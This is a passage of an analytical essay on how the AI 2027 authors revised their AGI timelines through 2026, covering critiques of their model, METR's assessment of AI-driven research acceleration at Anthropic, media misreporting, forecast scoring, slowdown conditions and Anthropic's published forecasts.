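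In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal criticized this model in detail. The main objection was to an assumption, which the forecasters gave a weight of about 40%, that each doubling of the time horizon would take 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, the next 3.645 and so on, infinitely many doublings take only 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite in less than four years, wherever it starts.

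The effect is easy to see if the starting point is absurd. These figures use Lifland's ten-year threshold, count a year as 2,000 working hours, and leave out any speed-up from AI doing AI research:

| Starting horizon | Time to threshold, constant doubling time | Time to threshold, each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 6 years | About 3 years |
| 15 nanoseconds | About 19.5 years | About 3.7 years |

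On the accelerating curve, an AI that could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work would be about eight months behind one that could manage 15 minutes. A Reddit user made the same change in the team's code and found that the most likely arrival date was still in mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the model's assumptions and barely on what AI can do today, and the forecasters had fixed one of those assumptions, the 10% figure, without any uncertainty around it.

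titotal accepted that a curve can be useful over a short stretch even if it later goes to infinity, but wanted evidence for this one and found very little. There were smaller complaints as well. For example, the team had argued that AI companies now release models sooner after training them, and had taken this as a sign of acceleration. titotal pointed out that it suggests the opposite, since part of the apparent speed-up would then come from quicker releases.

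Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty, dropped the argument about release dates, and apologised for posting a graph that didn't represent the model's typical output. They kept the accelerating curve, although they admitted that the choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. Lifland argued that going from tasks of 100 years to tasks of 1,000 years probably takes less new ability than going from one day to ten days, so doublings should get easier at some point. They agreed that they had little data for this but thought leaving it out would be worse. They said that without the acceleration, superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would be significantly less likely, though still above 10%.

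Some of the corrections came before the critique, in a revised model that Lifland put online in early June without announcing it. He also apologised for not announcing it. The revision moved the medians for the superhuman coder from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030, and still gave a chance of roughly 25–40% by the end of 2027. The reply to titotal first said that the criticisms did not significantly move the team's overall median, but a later edit said that the resulting changes plausibly would. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, citing the corrections and "downlift", evidence that AI tools can slow programmers down.

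It is hard to tell how much the model influenced anyone's dates. One reader complained that the forecasters had tuned its many free parameters to match what they already believed. The team replied that they had tried not to but had probably done so to some extent. Lifland's published dates moved earlier and later with the model's, but always differed from them. In April 2025 his own median for the superhuman coder was 2030, two or three years later than the model's, because he suspected that the model was missing some factors. Correcting the model then moved its median to about 2030 as well.

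### From August 2025 to January 2026

Kokotajlo based his next revision less on any model. In August 2025 he put his median at the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose view of the year's progress he broadly shared. In November he said "around 2030", explaining that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario.

Lifland moved to 2035 that month because of early results from a new model, the AI Futures Model, which the team released at the end of December. The model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) the Automated Coder would need, then simulated how AI would speed up the research that followed.

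Lifland adjusted the model's output in both directions. He set his median for the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model's. He set his median for AGI a year and a half earlier, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy, which he thought made the last stage too slow. Such adjustments are reasonable, but they mean that readers can't infer a forecaster's dates from the model's output alone.

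### What the newspapers compared

Several newspapers confused these things in January 2026. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* compared the scenario's "most likely year", 2027, with the new model's dates of the 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence. An article in Inc., *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), reported that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027 and was now "going back on" his predictions, with superintelligence due in 2034. He had never predicted that AI would destroy humanity in April 2027, and even in the scenario's worse ending, people survive until around 2030.

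Part of the mistake about dates was that the old figure was a mode, while the new one was neither a mode nor quite a median. The website produced the new figure by running the model once with every parameter at its median value, which can give a different date from the median of thousands of simulations. For example, if a project has two stages, each with a median length of one year and a long tail of possible delays, the median length of the whole project is usually more than two years.

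Third, the result used Lifland's parameters, which the website showed by default. Some newspapers mistook it for Kokotajlo's forecast, but Lifland's dates were years later than Kokotajlo's.

| What is compared | April 2025 | January 2026 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, according to Inc. | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | About 2.5 years |
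| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | About 3.5 years |

The Independent's estimate of "about a three-year delay" was nonetheless close to the actual changes. The article also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the team's timelines were already longer than 2027 when AI 2027 was published, so a careful reader could have worked out the problem from the article alone.

The team had made the error easy to make. It gave its medians little prominence, and it identified the website's default settings as Lifland's only in an explanation in the top-left corner. It has since switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters. The headlines reached more people than any correction was likely to. The Washington Post's headline, as listed by AI Futures Project, was "The world has a few more years".

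### The dates move earlier again

In April 2026, three months after those articles, the team shortened its forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to METR's time horizons. A new version of METR's measurements, with more long tasks, had shown faster growth, and three new models had stayed on the faster trend. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new version, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Tenfold a year is a doubling every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

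Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This requirement was his own judgement rather than a METR measurement. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or roughly six months at his new rate, so if growth is a simple exponential, lowering the requirement accounts for about a third of his shift. He kept the same definition of the Automated Coder but changed his proxy for it, and outsiders have no good way to check that change.

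The team also gave some softer reasons. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion nine months after its release. Researchers at AI companies who had predicted early automation were standing by their prediction, and the team gave this a little weight. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had also estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate later raised to 75%. At 65%, the Automated Coder would arrive in 2028.

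By August the team trusted time horizons less. Nobody knew which horizon corresponds to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and people still disagreed about how sharply the trend would curve upwards. titotal had made a similar complaint fourteen months earlier. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* therefore added two other measures, and the team gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies.

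For the simplest version of this method, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20, and that the gain from AI (uplift minus 1) was doubling every 5 months. Growing the gain from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

The weak point is the first number. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who find AI useful were less willing to take part. In a survey, Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The same calculation gives May 2029 if the true figure is 1.2 and September 2027 if it is 4. The doubling time is also uncertain. Anthropic's surveys had gone from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which is a doubling about every two months, but the team adjusted this to 3.5 months because the latest model was above the company's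 long-term trend. Kokotajlo then settled on 5 months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

The other new measure was revenue. Leading AI companies' revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The team extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it reached the Automated Coder. This is a rough guide because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company sells to customers.

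All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he chose the parameters for all three. The team admitted that it might have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, though it had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing parameters. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved to November 2027, earlier than the simple calculation gave, because the full model also includes AI speeding up its own development. Lifland's median moved to January 2030. Brendan Halstead, publishing a forecast with them for the first time, gave January 2029.

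The three authors disagreed widely about how late the Automated Coder might arrive, which these medians don't show. All three gave it a 10% chance of arriving by a date in the first half of 2027. But Kokotajlo was 90% sure it would arrive by April 2030, Halstead by January 2050, and Lifland by October 2070. If it took more than a decade to arrive, that would count heavily against Kokotajlo's forecast but only slightly against Lifland's.

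In the August update, the team also made all its forecasts from then on conditional on no deliberate slowdowns, and announced that it had edited its older supplementary material to match. That material had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns, but the team hadn't thought much about this, and some members had been assuming the opposite. A forecast that assumes no slowdowns will be earlier than one that allows for them, so the August dates aren't strictly comparable with the older ones.

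### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The largest revision came in November 2026, less than three months later, and most of it was based on a single report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up AI development at the company. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

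METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It based this on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had been growing 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI. It was less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably also mattered.

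The "twice as fast" estimate is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. The result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

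Outsiders also can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that it had redacted more than half of the evidence it found most informative. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took METR's figures to imply that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Roughly, 1.9 is an extra 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. They calculated that this speed-up was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive of the three sets, the August version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026 below 4%.

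When a measurement contradicts a forecast this strongly, either may be wrong. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and a report then finds one. If such a report would find a large speed-up 80% of the time when there is one and 10% of the time when there isn't, the forecaster should now give the speed-up a 25% chance of being real. If the false-alarm rate is only 2%, that chance rises to about 63%. The result depends on how reliable the report is, and readers have to take that largely on trust because so much of the evidence is redacted. The team had some reason to move further towards the report's finding than this calculation suggests, because it had never fully trusted its model, and a forecaster who doubts a model should give more than 4% to outcomes that are very unlikely under it.

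The team then estimated when SAR would arrive in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far AI has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
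| Use a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

Most of these methods leave out the further acceleration that more automation would bring, so their dates could be too late. The dates could also all be too early, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company over about a year. The last method keeps only the rare simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress this much, so its date depends on unlikely outcomes of a model that the same evidence had just shown to be wrong about something. When the team also required the simulations to match its estimate for May 2026, a speed-up of only 1.2, the date moved later.

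All the authors now think a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone substantially slows AI down. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%, so some of them still think it probably won't arrive by then. Journalists could misreport the post's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", in the same way newspapers misreported the original scenario.

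The authors published quickly because they thought the subject was urgent, and they warned that the modelling might contain errors. They tried to work out what had gone wrong with the August model but reached no firm conclusion.

### Objections to the November update

Other people who follow AI closely moved their forecasts in the same direction, by different amounts. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed with the direction of the update but put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He worried that people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought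 that much of the shift was overdue, since the AI companies had been describing this pace for months.

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) contains the most detailed criticism, though Tadepalli had largely endorsed METR's findings two weeks earlier. The first objection is to the step from SAR to AGI. METR studied whether AI speeds up AI research. Many people with long timelines would accept that it does, but argue that slow data collection will still hold AI up in other fields. METR's report contains no evidence on that point, so it shouldn't change their minds about it.

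This seems right, and it matters much more for the team's 35–65% estimate for AGI than for its SAR forecast. The team's model treats AGI as a further milestone of AI research, so faster research brings both dates forward. Someone who rejects that link could accept all of METR's findings, expect SAR in 2027, and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

The second objection is that, according to Tadepalli, METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models as an explanation, but not in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive would want to give them more experiments to run, so Tadepalli thinks experimental computation has probably grown faster than usual. A model of Greenblatt's implies that if it had grown at twice its normal rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli expects the growth in experimental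 computation to matter about as much as AI's help does. If so, METR's 80% is too high, and so is the 1.7 that the team derived from it.

The third is that staff exaggerate how much AI helps them. METR describes informal polls in which Anthropic's employees reported how much the latest model sped up their work, and by October 2026 the answer had reached 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI's help could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli now thinks that even a sevenfold speed-up is implausible, because a company that believed in it should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier AI. (These figures fit a rule that output grows with the square root of headcount, so that fifty times as many people work about seven times as fast.)

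OpenAI asked its researchers a version of this question. The median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's computing power, to use frontier AI rather than GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. The 1.3 figure leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing, and Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

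Tadepalli's two figures, 1.24 for experiments and about 1.1 for AI's help, multiply to nearly 1.4. That is well below METR's main estimate of 1.9, but it matches the estimate METR got when it included models from other developers, so the dispute is partly about which of METR's estimates to believe.

Tadepalli's fourth objection is that Google DeepMind's latest Gemini models have caught up with OpenAI's and Anthropic's on public benchmarks, although many people, including Tadepalli, had assumed that DeepMind's internal models were weaker. If AI's help with research were now decisive, a company with weaker AI should have fallen further behind. This evidence is only suggestive, as Tadepalli partly concedes, because companies don't publish how good their internal models are. Tadepalli also finds it suspicious that people's updates have been so asymmetric.

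The November update had already allowed for some of this. Lifland and colleagues warned that self-reported speed-ups might be too high, and the method that relied on them most directly gave the latest date in their list, mid-2028. The objection about experimental computation is more serious, because the figure of 1.7 depends on METR's guess about how much of the acceleration comes from AI. If the total were METR's lower figure of 1.4 and AI were responsible for half of the acceleration, AI's contribution would be a speed-up of about 1.2, the same as the team's estimate for May, six months before it moved its dates.

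## Whether the AI 2027 revisions were updating or moved goalposts

By November 2026 the AI 2027 team once again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. Between its first forecast and this one, the team had changed its dates, its main milestone and its conditions. People disagree about whether it made these changes in response to evidence or to avoid having its forecasts tested.

A critic would start with the title, which named 2027 although none of the authors thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of that year. They waited more than seven months to add a clarifying note to the foreword. Their main milestone changed from the superhuman coder to the Automated Coder, and then to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They did not make clear until August 2026 that their forecasts assumed no deliberate slowdown. Yet their public message stayed the same each time the dates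 changed. In January 2026, when its medians were years later than before, AI Futures Project listed the beliefs it had held since publication, including that AGI might come soon and that people should therefore prepare. The critic would conclude that if no date can change the advice, the dates exist to get attention.

The team has a good answer to much of this. Kokotajlo announced his move from 2027 to 2028 two months before the scenario came out. The team has since published a dated history of his and Lifland's medians, with reasons for most of the changes. It has also admitted errors and paid a critic for finding some of them. It has moved its dates in both directions, as it had said it would, and someone trying to avoid being wrong about 2027 would be unlikely to return to it with less than fourteen months to go.

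The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Most complaints about the title concern how the authors presented the forecast, while most of the defence concerns how they revised it.

### The dispute over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, wrote online that the title "AI 2027" meant "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors had gained short-term attention in a way that hurt people who were more cooperative. If 2027 passes uneventfully, others who warn about AI will share the embarrassment, although they had no say in the title. A blogger who criticised the forecasts similarly feared that by 2028 the public might take AI safety no more seriously than it took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013.

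Kokotajlo replied to Yudkowsky that the team had interviewed him early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had complained. Yudkowsky had said nothing because he expected complaining to have no effect, and he accepted that this might have been a mistake. When the team voted on a name, Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 forecast "What 2026 Looks Like", which held up well. In hindsight he thought only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. But another commenter pointed out that the scenario contains only about seven paragraphs on superintelligence, so this title would have misled people in a different way.

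Someone else in the discussion argued that the title would hardly matter. If AI has obviously transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the title against the authors, and if it is still an ordinary technology, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have spared them criticism. This argument leaves out the possibility that AI keeps improving quickly and AGI arrives in 2029. Governments would then have to decide during 2028 whether to listen to people who appeared to have named the wrong year.

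Naming a year helps accountability because everyone can see when it has passed. A team that mainly wanted to avoid being wrong would have preferred the title "What Superintelligence Looks Like", which names no date. The title "AI 2027" is therefore poor evidence of evasion, though it is much better evidence of overstatement, especially for Lifland, who regarded the scenario as roughly his 80th percentile for speed.

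Kokotajlo and Lifland disclosed their uncertainty in the post that launched the scenario, writing "We are highly uncertain, of course". Kokotajlo later pointed out that a footnote on the front page had given their medians as somewhat later than 2027, and that he had mentioned his own later date in interviews, starting with the first. The November 2025 note therefore made an existing disclosure more prominent.

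Still, a footnote does little to correct the impression a title gives. In the experiment with US intelligence reports, about half the people given a link or pop-up ignored it. The blogger argued that the scenario's citations, statistics and month-by-month detail conveyed a confidence that no disclaimer could remove. Lifland had hesitated to add stronger disclaimers because he thought they might lead some readers to dismiss work he considered informative.

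In reply to the blogger, Lifland called the worry about 2028 very reasonable. He said the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at release, or taken the time to move the story later once Kokotajlo's median had changed to 2028. He told AXRP that the name had contributed to people focusing on the date more than the team had anticipated, although he thought many of them had moved their views in the right direction. The scenario got far more attention than the team expected, about the 90th percentile of what Lifland had thought possible. That partly excuses the team for not anticipating every misreading in April 2025, but it is a weaker excuse for leaving the foreword unchanged until November, when the team had known for months how many people were reading it.

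The critics are mostly right about the presentation, and Lifland concedes much of their case. The title featured the authors' modal year, but most readers would expect a year in the title to be their best estimate of the date.

### Whether the revisions followed evidence and cost anything

The team announced nearly all of its revisions, though not Lifland's corrected model of June 2025. The August 2026 edits to the older supplementary material are a smaller problem. The team announced them, but a dated note beside the original wording would have let readers compare the two versions on the page.

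The team also gave reasons for its revisions, though a forecaster can nearly always find one. Comparing its revisions with those of people who had not put a year in their title is a better check. Most forecasters who had published comparable dates moved them later during 2025 and earlier at the start of 2026, as the team did. Mowshowitz describes several more who revised after METR's report on Anthropic in the autumn. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. These people read each other's work, so some of the agreement may be herding, but it still makes it less likely that the team moved its dates simply to protect its reputation.

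To work out what the team might lose by revising its forecasts, we need the probability of AGI by a fixed date. The team has mostly published medians, but some probabilities for the end of 2027 are available, and others can be roughly inferred from what the authors have said. The early 2026 figure comes from Lifland's interview with AXRP.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 |
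|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Kokotajlo | At least 50%, since his median was 2027 |
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | Reportedly about 40% |
| April 2025 | Lifland | About 20%, if the scenario was his 80th percentile |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo | About 20% |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Below 50%, since his median was later |
| November 2026 | All authors | 35–65%, if nobody substantially slows AI down |

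If 2027 ends without AGI, Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast will get a Brier score of 0.16, his early 2026 forecast will get 0.04, and the November forecasts will get between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the author. Kokotajlo moved his timeline later during 2025, which reduced the potential penalty for his newest forecast. The team then moved its timelines earlier again, which raised the potential penalty to roughly three to ten times that of his early 2026 forecast.

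This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI 2027 was meant to create urgency without the risk of being wrong. A cynic can reply that it gets attention now and won't get its bad score until 2028. That may be a reason to distrust the numbers, but it is a charge of exaggerating rather than moving goalposts, and the remedy is to keep the November forecast on record and score it.

Kokotajlo's changes of mind aren't suspiciously large either. If he is now at the top of the team's range, his probability went from 40% to 20% and then to 65%. The squared changes add up to 0.2² + 0.45², or about 0.24, which is what a rational forecaster who starts at 40% should expect over the whole life of the question. The total will rise when the question is resolved, but an honest forecaster's total can easily exceed the average. This check is rough because some probabilities are missing.

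The revisions also had some immediate drawbacks for the team. Newspapers treated the later dates as a retreat, and the team's errors are public. The team had also asked sceptics to bet against it, and many accepted, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027 media reactions criticism*.

### Whether the team still grades the old scenario

Lifland and Kokotajlo kept publishing grades for their old scenario, which forecasters who wanted people to forget it wouldn't do. In February 2026 they reported that progress was at 65% of the predicted pace, based on an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions would have made the scenario look better, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they thought this was a worse measure and left it out of the headline.

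Grading a forecast by the percentage of its predicted pace is generous, because it treats a missed date as a delay. The AI 2027 scenario runs for about 33 months, from April 2025 to the end of 2027. At 75% of that pace, the same events would take 44 months and finish around the end of 2028. The percentage helps in working out a new date, but it can't show whether 40% was a good probability for the old one.

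In August the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the team's estimate to 70–90%. Part of this rise may come from changes to the test. The team had removed some older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing power in late 2025, and had started grading AI's effect on research inside companies separately from its effect in public. Dropping predictions whose dates have passed may be reasonable, but readers can't tell how much of the rise came from AI progress.

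In the same update, the team judged the scenario's account of early 2026 very accurate but thought its account of mid-2026 was more of a miss. China did not appear to have combined its AI projects as the scenario describes, and the leading American companies hadn't reached the level of security it describes. The largest error concerned how important the public thinks AI is. The team wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey to measure this, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier.

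A commenter objected that the team's impression came from an unrepresentative group of people. A team member agreed that readers should trust the chosen measure over the team's own impressions, but also suggested that public awareness perhaps shouldn't count towards the pace of AI progress. Leaving it out would have made the pace look faster and the team's dates earlier. The suggestion is reasonable, since public inattention doesn't slow AI progress, but an independent judge should make that kind of decision. The team has kept the measure in for now, which counts in its favour.

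### Changing the milestone

The first change of milestone made the target easier. At the end of 2025, the Automated Coder replaced the superhuman coder of April 2025, which is somewhat more capable. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030, and in January 2026 his median for the Automated Coder was early 2032. The two dates are about two years apart, but because the later one is for an easier milestone, his forecast for the same level of capability had slipped by more than that.

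This would have been a good way to hide a retreat if the team had not also published medians for AGI itself. Lifland's median moved later by about three and a half years in the same period, so anyone following the AGI dates could see the full slip.

The change to SAR, by contrast, made the team's claim bolder. In November it said that SAR would probably arrive in 2027. An automated researcher has to do more than an automated programmer, including judging well which experiments to run, and in August 2026 Kokotajlo expected SAR about a year after the Automated Coder.

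The team could still use SAR later to avoid conceding that its AGI forecast was wrong. If 2027 ends with SAR but without AGI, the team could announce that the intelligence explosion had begun on schedule. Critics such as Tadepalli, who separate progress in AI research from progress in other fields, could respond that the AI still can't do most other jobs.

In that outcome, the team would deserve credit for SAR, which it called likely, and a penalty for the 35–65% it gave to AGI. The scenario's date for superintelligence, the end of 2027, would also have been wrong.

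The revisions themselves were mostly updates rather than moved goalposts. The team moved its forecasts both later and earlier on evidence that also persuaded others, and its latest revision made its forecast easier to prove wrong. The weakest parts of its record are that it corrected its model without announcing the change, used an easier coding milestone and grades its own forecasts.

### Advice that doesn't depend on the date

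The critic also complained that the team wanted people to prepare for AGI whether its forecasts moved earlier or later. That can be reasonable, because a precaution is worth taking whenever the probability is above some threshold. If preparing for AGI is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, the advice should be the same at 10% as at 50%.

A more disruptive measure, such as a pause, might be justified only if the probability is above 30%. A forecaster who went from 40% to 20% and then to 50% should have recommended the pause, withdrawn the recommendation, and then renewed it. Someone who recommended it throughout would need to think that the pause was less disruptive or the danger greater than in this example.

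The team's advice has changed somewhat more than the critic suggests. In January 2026 it told people to be prepared. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July the team proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more openness from AI companies and spreading power among more companies and countries. By November, Lifland and colleagues were calling it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI. The tone became more urgent as the forecast dates moved earlier, which is what one would expect if the team takes its forecasts seriously.

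The July proposal came before the largest revision, when Kokotajlo still gave AGI less than a 50% chance by the end of 2027. But for a plan that lasts until 2040, the probability of AGI by 2040 is more relevant. A forecaster can halve the probability for the next year while barely changing it for the next fifteen. Even in January 2026, when their medians were at their latest, Kokotajlo and Lifland both thought AGI more likely than not before 2040.

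The team's advice seems to depend more on safety than on dates. The team wants to prevent dangerous AI until people know with high confidence how to build it safely, and it doesn't think researchers are just a year or two from that point. Convincing evidence that alignment was nearly solved should therefore weaken its case for a pause, even if AGI was close. If its median forecast moved to 2060, the case for preparing might survive, but the current urgency would be hard to justify. The team would be easier to hold to account if it said in advance how late its dates would have to move before it withdrew the call for a pause.

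Using a small probability to create urgency can also backfire. In an online discussion with Kokotajlo, one reader suggested that AI 2027 was really a way to make people think about a 10% chance they had been treating as far smaller. Another replied that most people hear 10% as either "it won't happen" or "it definitely will", so a vivid scenario would move them from the first reaction to the second. When the scenario failed to come true, they would use that in 2028 to dismiss other warnings. Kokotajlo denied exaggerating for effect and said he had honestly believed the timeline was that short. His reported 40% supports him, but the second reader's warning still applies to anyone who gives the same advice at 10%.

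### How large a slowdown would void the forecast

The condition about slowdowns has already had a small test. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. At the end of November, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

If the August condition that AI goes "as fast as is technically feasible" is taken literally, Anthropic's delay breaks it and voids the forecasts. The November wording is more sensible because it excludes only a "substantial deliberate slowdown". But "substantial" needs a number here, for the same reason it does in "substantial chance".

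In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports an estimate from the team's model that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic delayed one training run without stopping its other research. If the estimate is roughly right, this delay can't explain why a forecast missed by months.

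Lifland also estimated the effect of waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for AI research. Anthropic is trying a 14-day period, and Amodei has suggested that the law require 60 to 90 days. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 48% chance of arriving during 2027 if nobody slows it down, spread evenly at 4 percentage points a month. Each delay would move the last part of that probability past the end of 2027.

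| Slowdown | Estimated median delay | Probability pushed past the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| One training run starts six weeks late | 2–3 days | Less than half a point |
| 14-day wait, used throughout the period of fastest progress | About 4 weeks | About 4 points |
| 60–90 day wait from January 2027 | 3.5–5 months | 14–20 points |
| Slowdown that delays AGI by a full year (invented) | 1 year | All 48 points |

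The first delay is too small to matter. The third could make a correct forecast about the technology look like a failure, but judges could still score the forecast by extending the deadline by the estimated delay, to somewhere between mid-April and the end of May 2028. The forecast would count as correct only if AGI arrived before then. People would argue about arrivals near the new deadline, especially because the delay estimates are very uncertain.

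If a delay lasted a year or more, the allowance would be as long as the forecast period, and the result would depend more on the allowance than on what happened. A reasonable rule might ignore delays of less than a month, extend the deadline for delays of up to six months, and void the forecast for longer delays. Agreeing on the limits before the end of 2027 matters more than their exact values.

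The rule also has to treat success and failure alike. If AGI arrived in 2027 despite a long slowdown, the team would naturally want credit. But if the slowdown would also have excused a failure, the forecast could be counted as right but not as wrong. Either both outcomes should count, with a later deadline, or neither should.

The team also isn't neutral in estimating the delay from Anthropic's measures. It now has a reason to understate the delay, because it wants much stronger measures, but it will have a reason to overstate it if the deadline passes without AGI. Lifland's estimate of 2 to 3 days is useful because he published it before the team had a reason to exaggerate, and he would now have to explain any much larger figure.

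A bigger difficulty is that the team is campaigning for companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and for governments to negotiate a slowdown lasting many years, which would void its forecast. If they agreed to start early in 2027, nobody could find out whether the team's 35–65% had been too high. People could still check whether AI had been speeding up research before the pause as much as the team believed.

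## How AI company leaders have stated and changed their dates

The heads of AI companies can order a slowdown, which the AI 2027 authors can only campaign for. Company heads also decide how much to spend on the next model and what to announce about it, so when they predict AGI they are partly predicting their own decisions. They seldom give probabilities, so checking their forecasts requires reading their wording closely.

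### Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"

Anthropic has published its best-known forecast in versions that don't agree. In March 2025 it announced on its website that it had sent the White House recommendations on AI policy, and wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It attributed this forecast to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. But Greenblatt pointed out in his Redwood Research post that Amodei's claim in the essay was weaker. Amodei had written that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and that there were "ways it could take much longer". In the document it sent to the government, dated 6 March, Anthropic (2025) was also more cautious, writing that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027".

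The public therefore got a bolder forecast than the government did. If powerful AI arrives in October 2027, the forecast on the website will have been wrong, but the one given to the government will look right. Even if it arrives in 2035, the forecast given to the government won't be strictly false, because "could emerge as soon as" gives only an earliest date.

One sentence in the submission was unhedged. It said that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt thought this implied a probability of perhaps 80%. Anthropic is easier to hold to this sentence than to any claim that uses "could", although the deadline is about a year and a half later than the one on the website.

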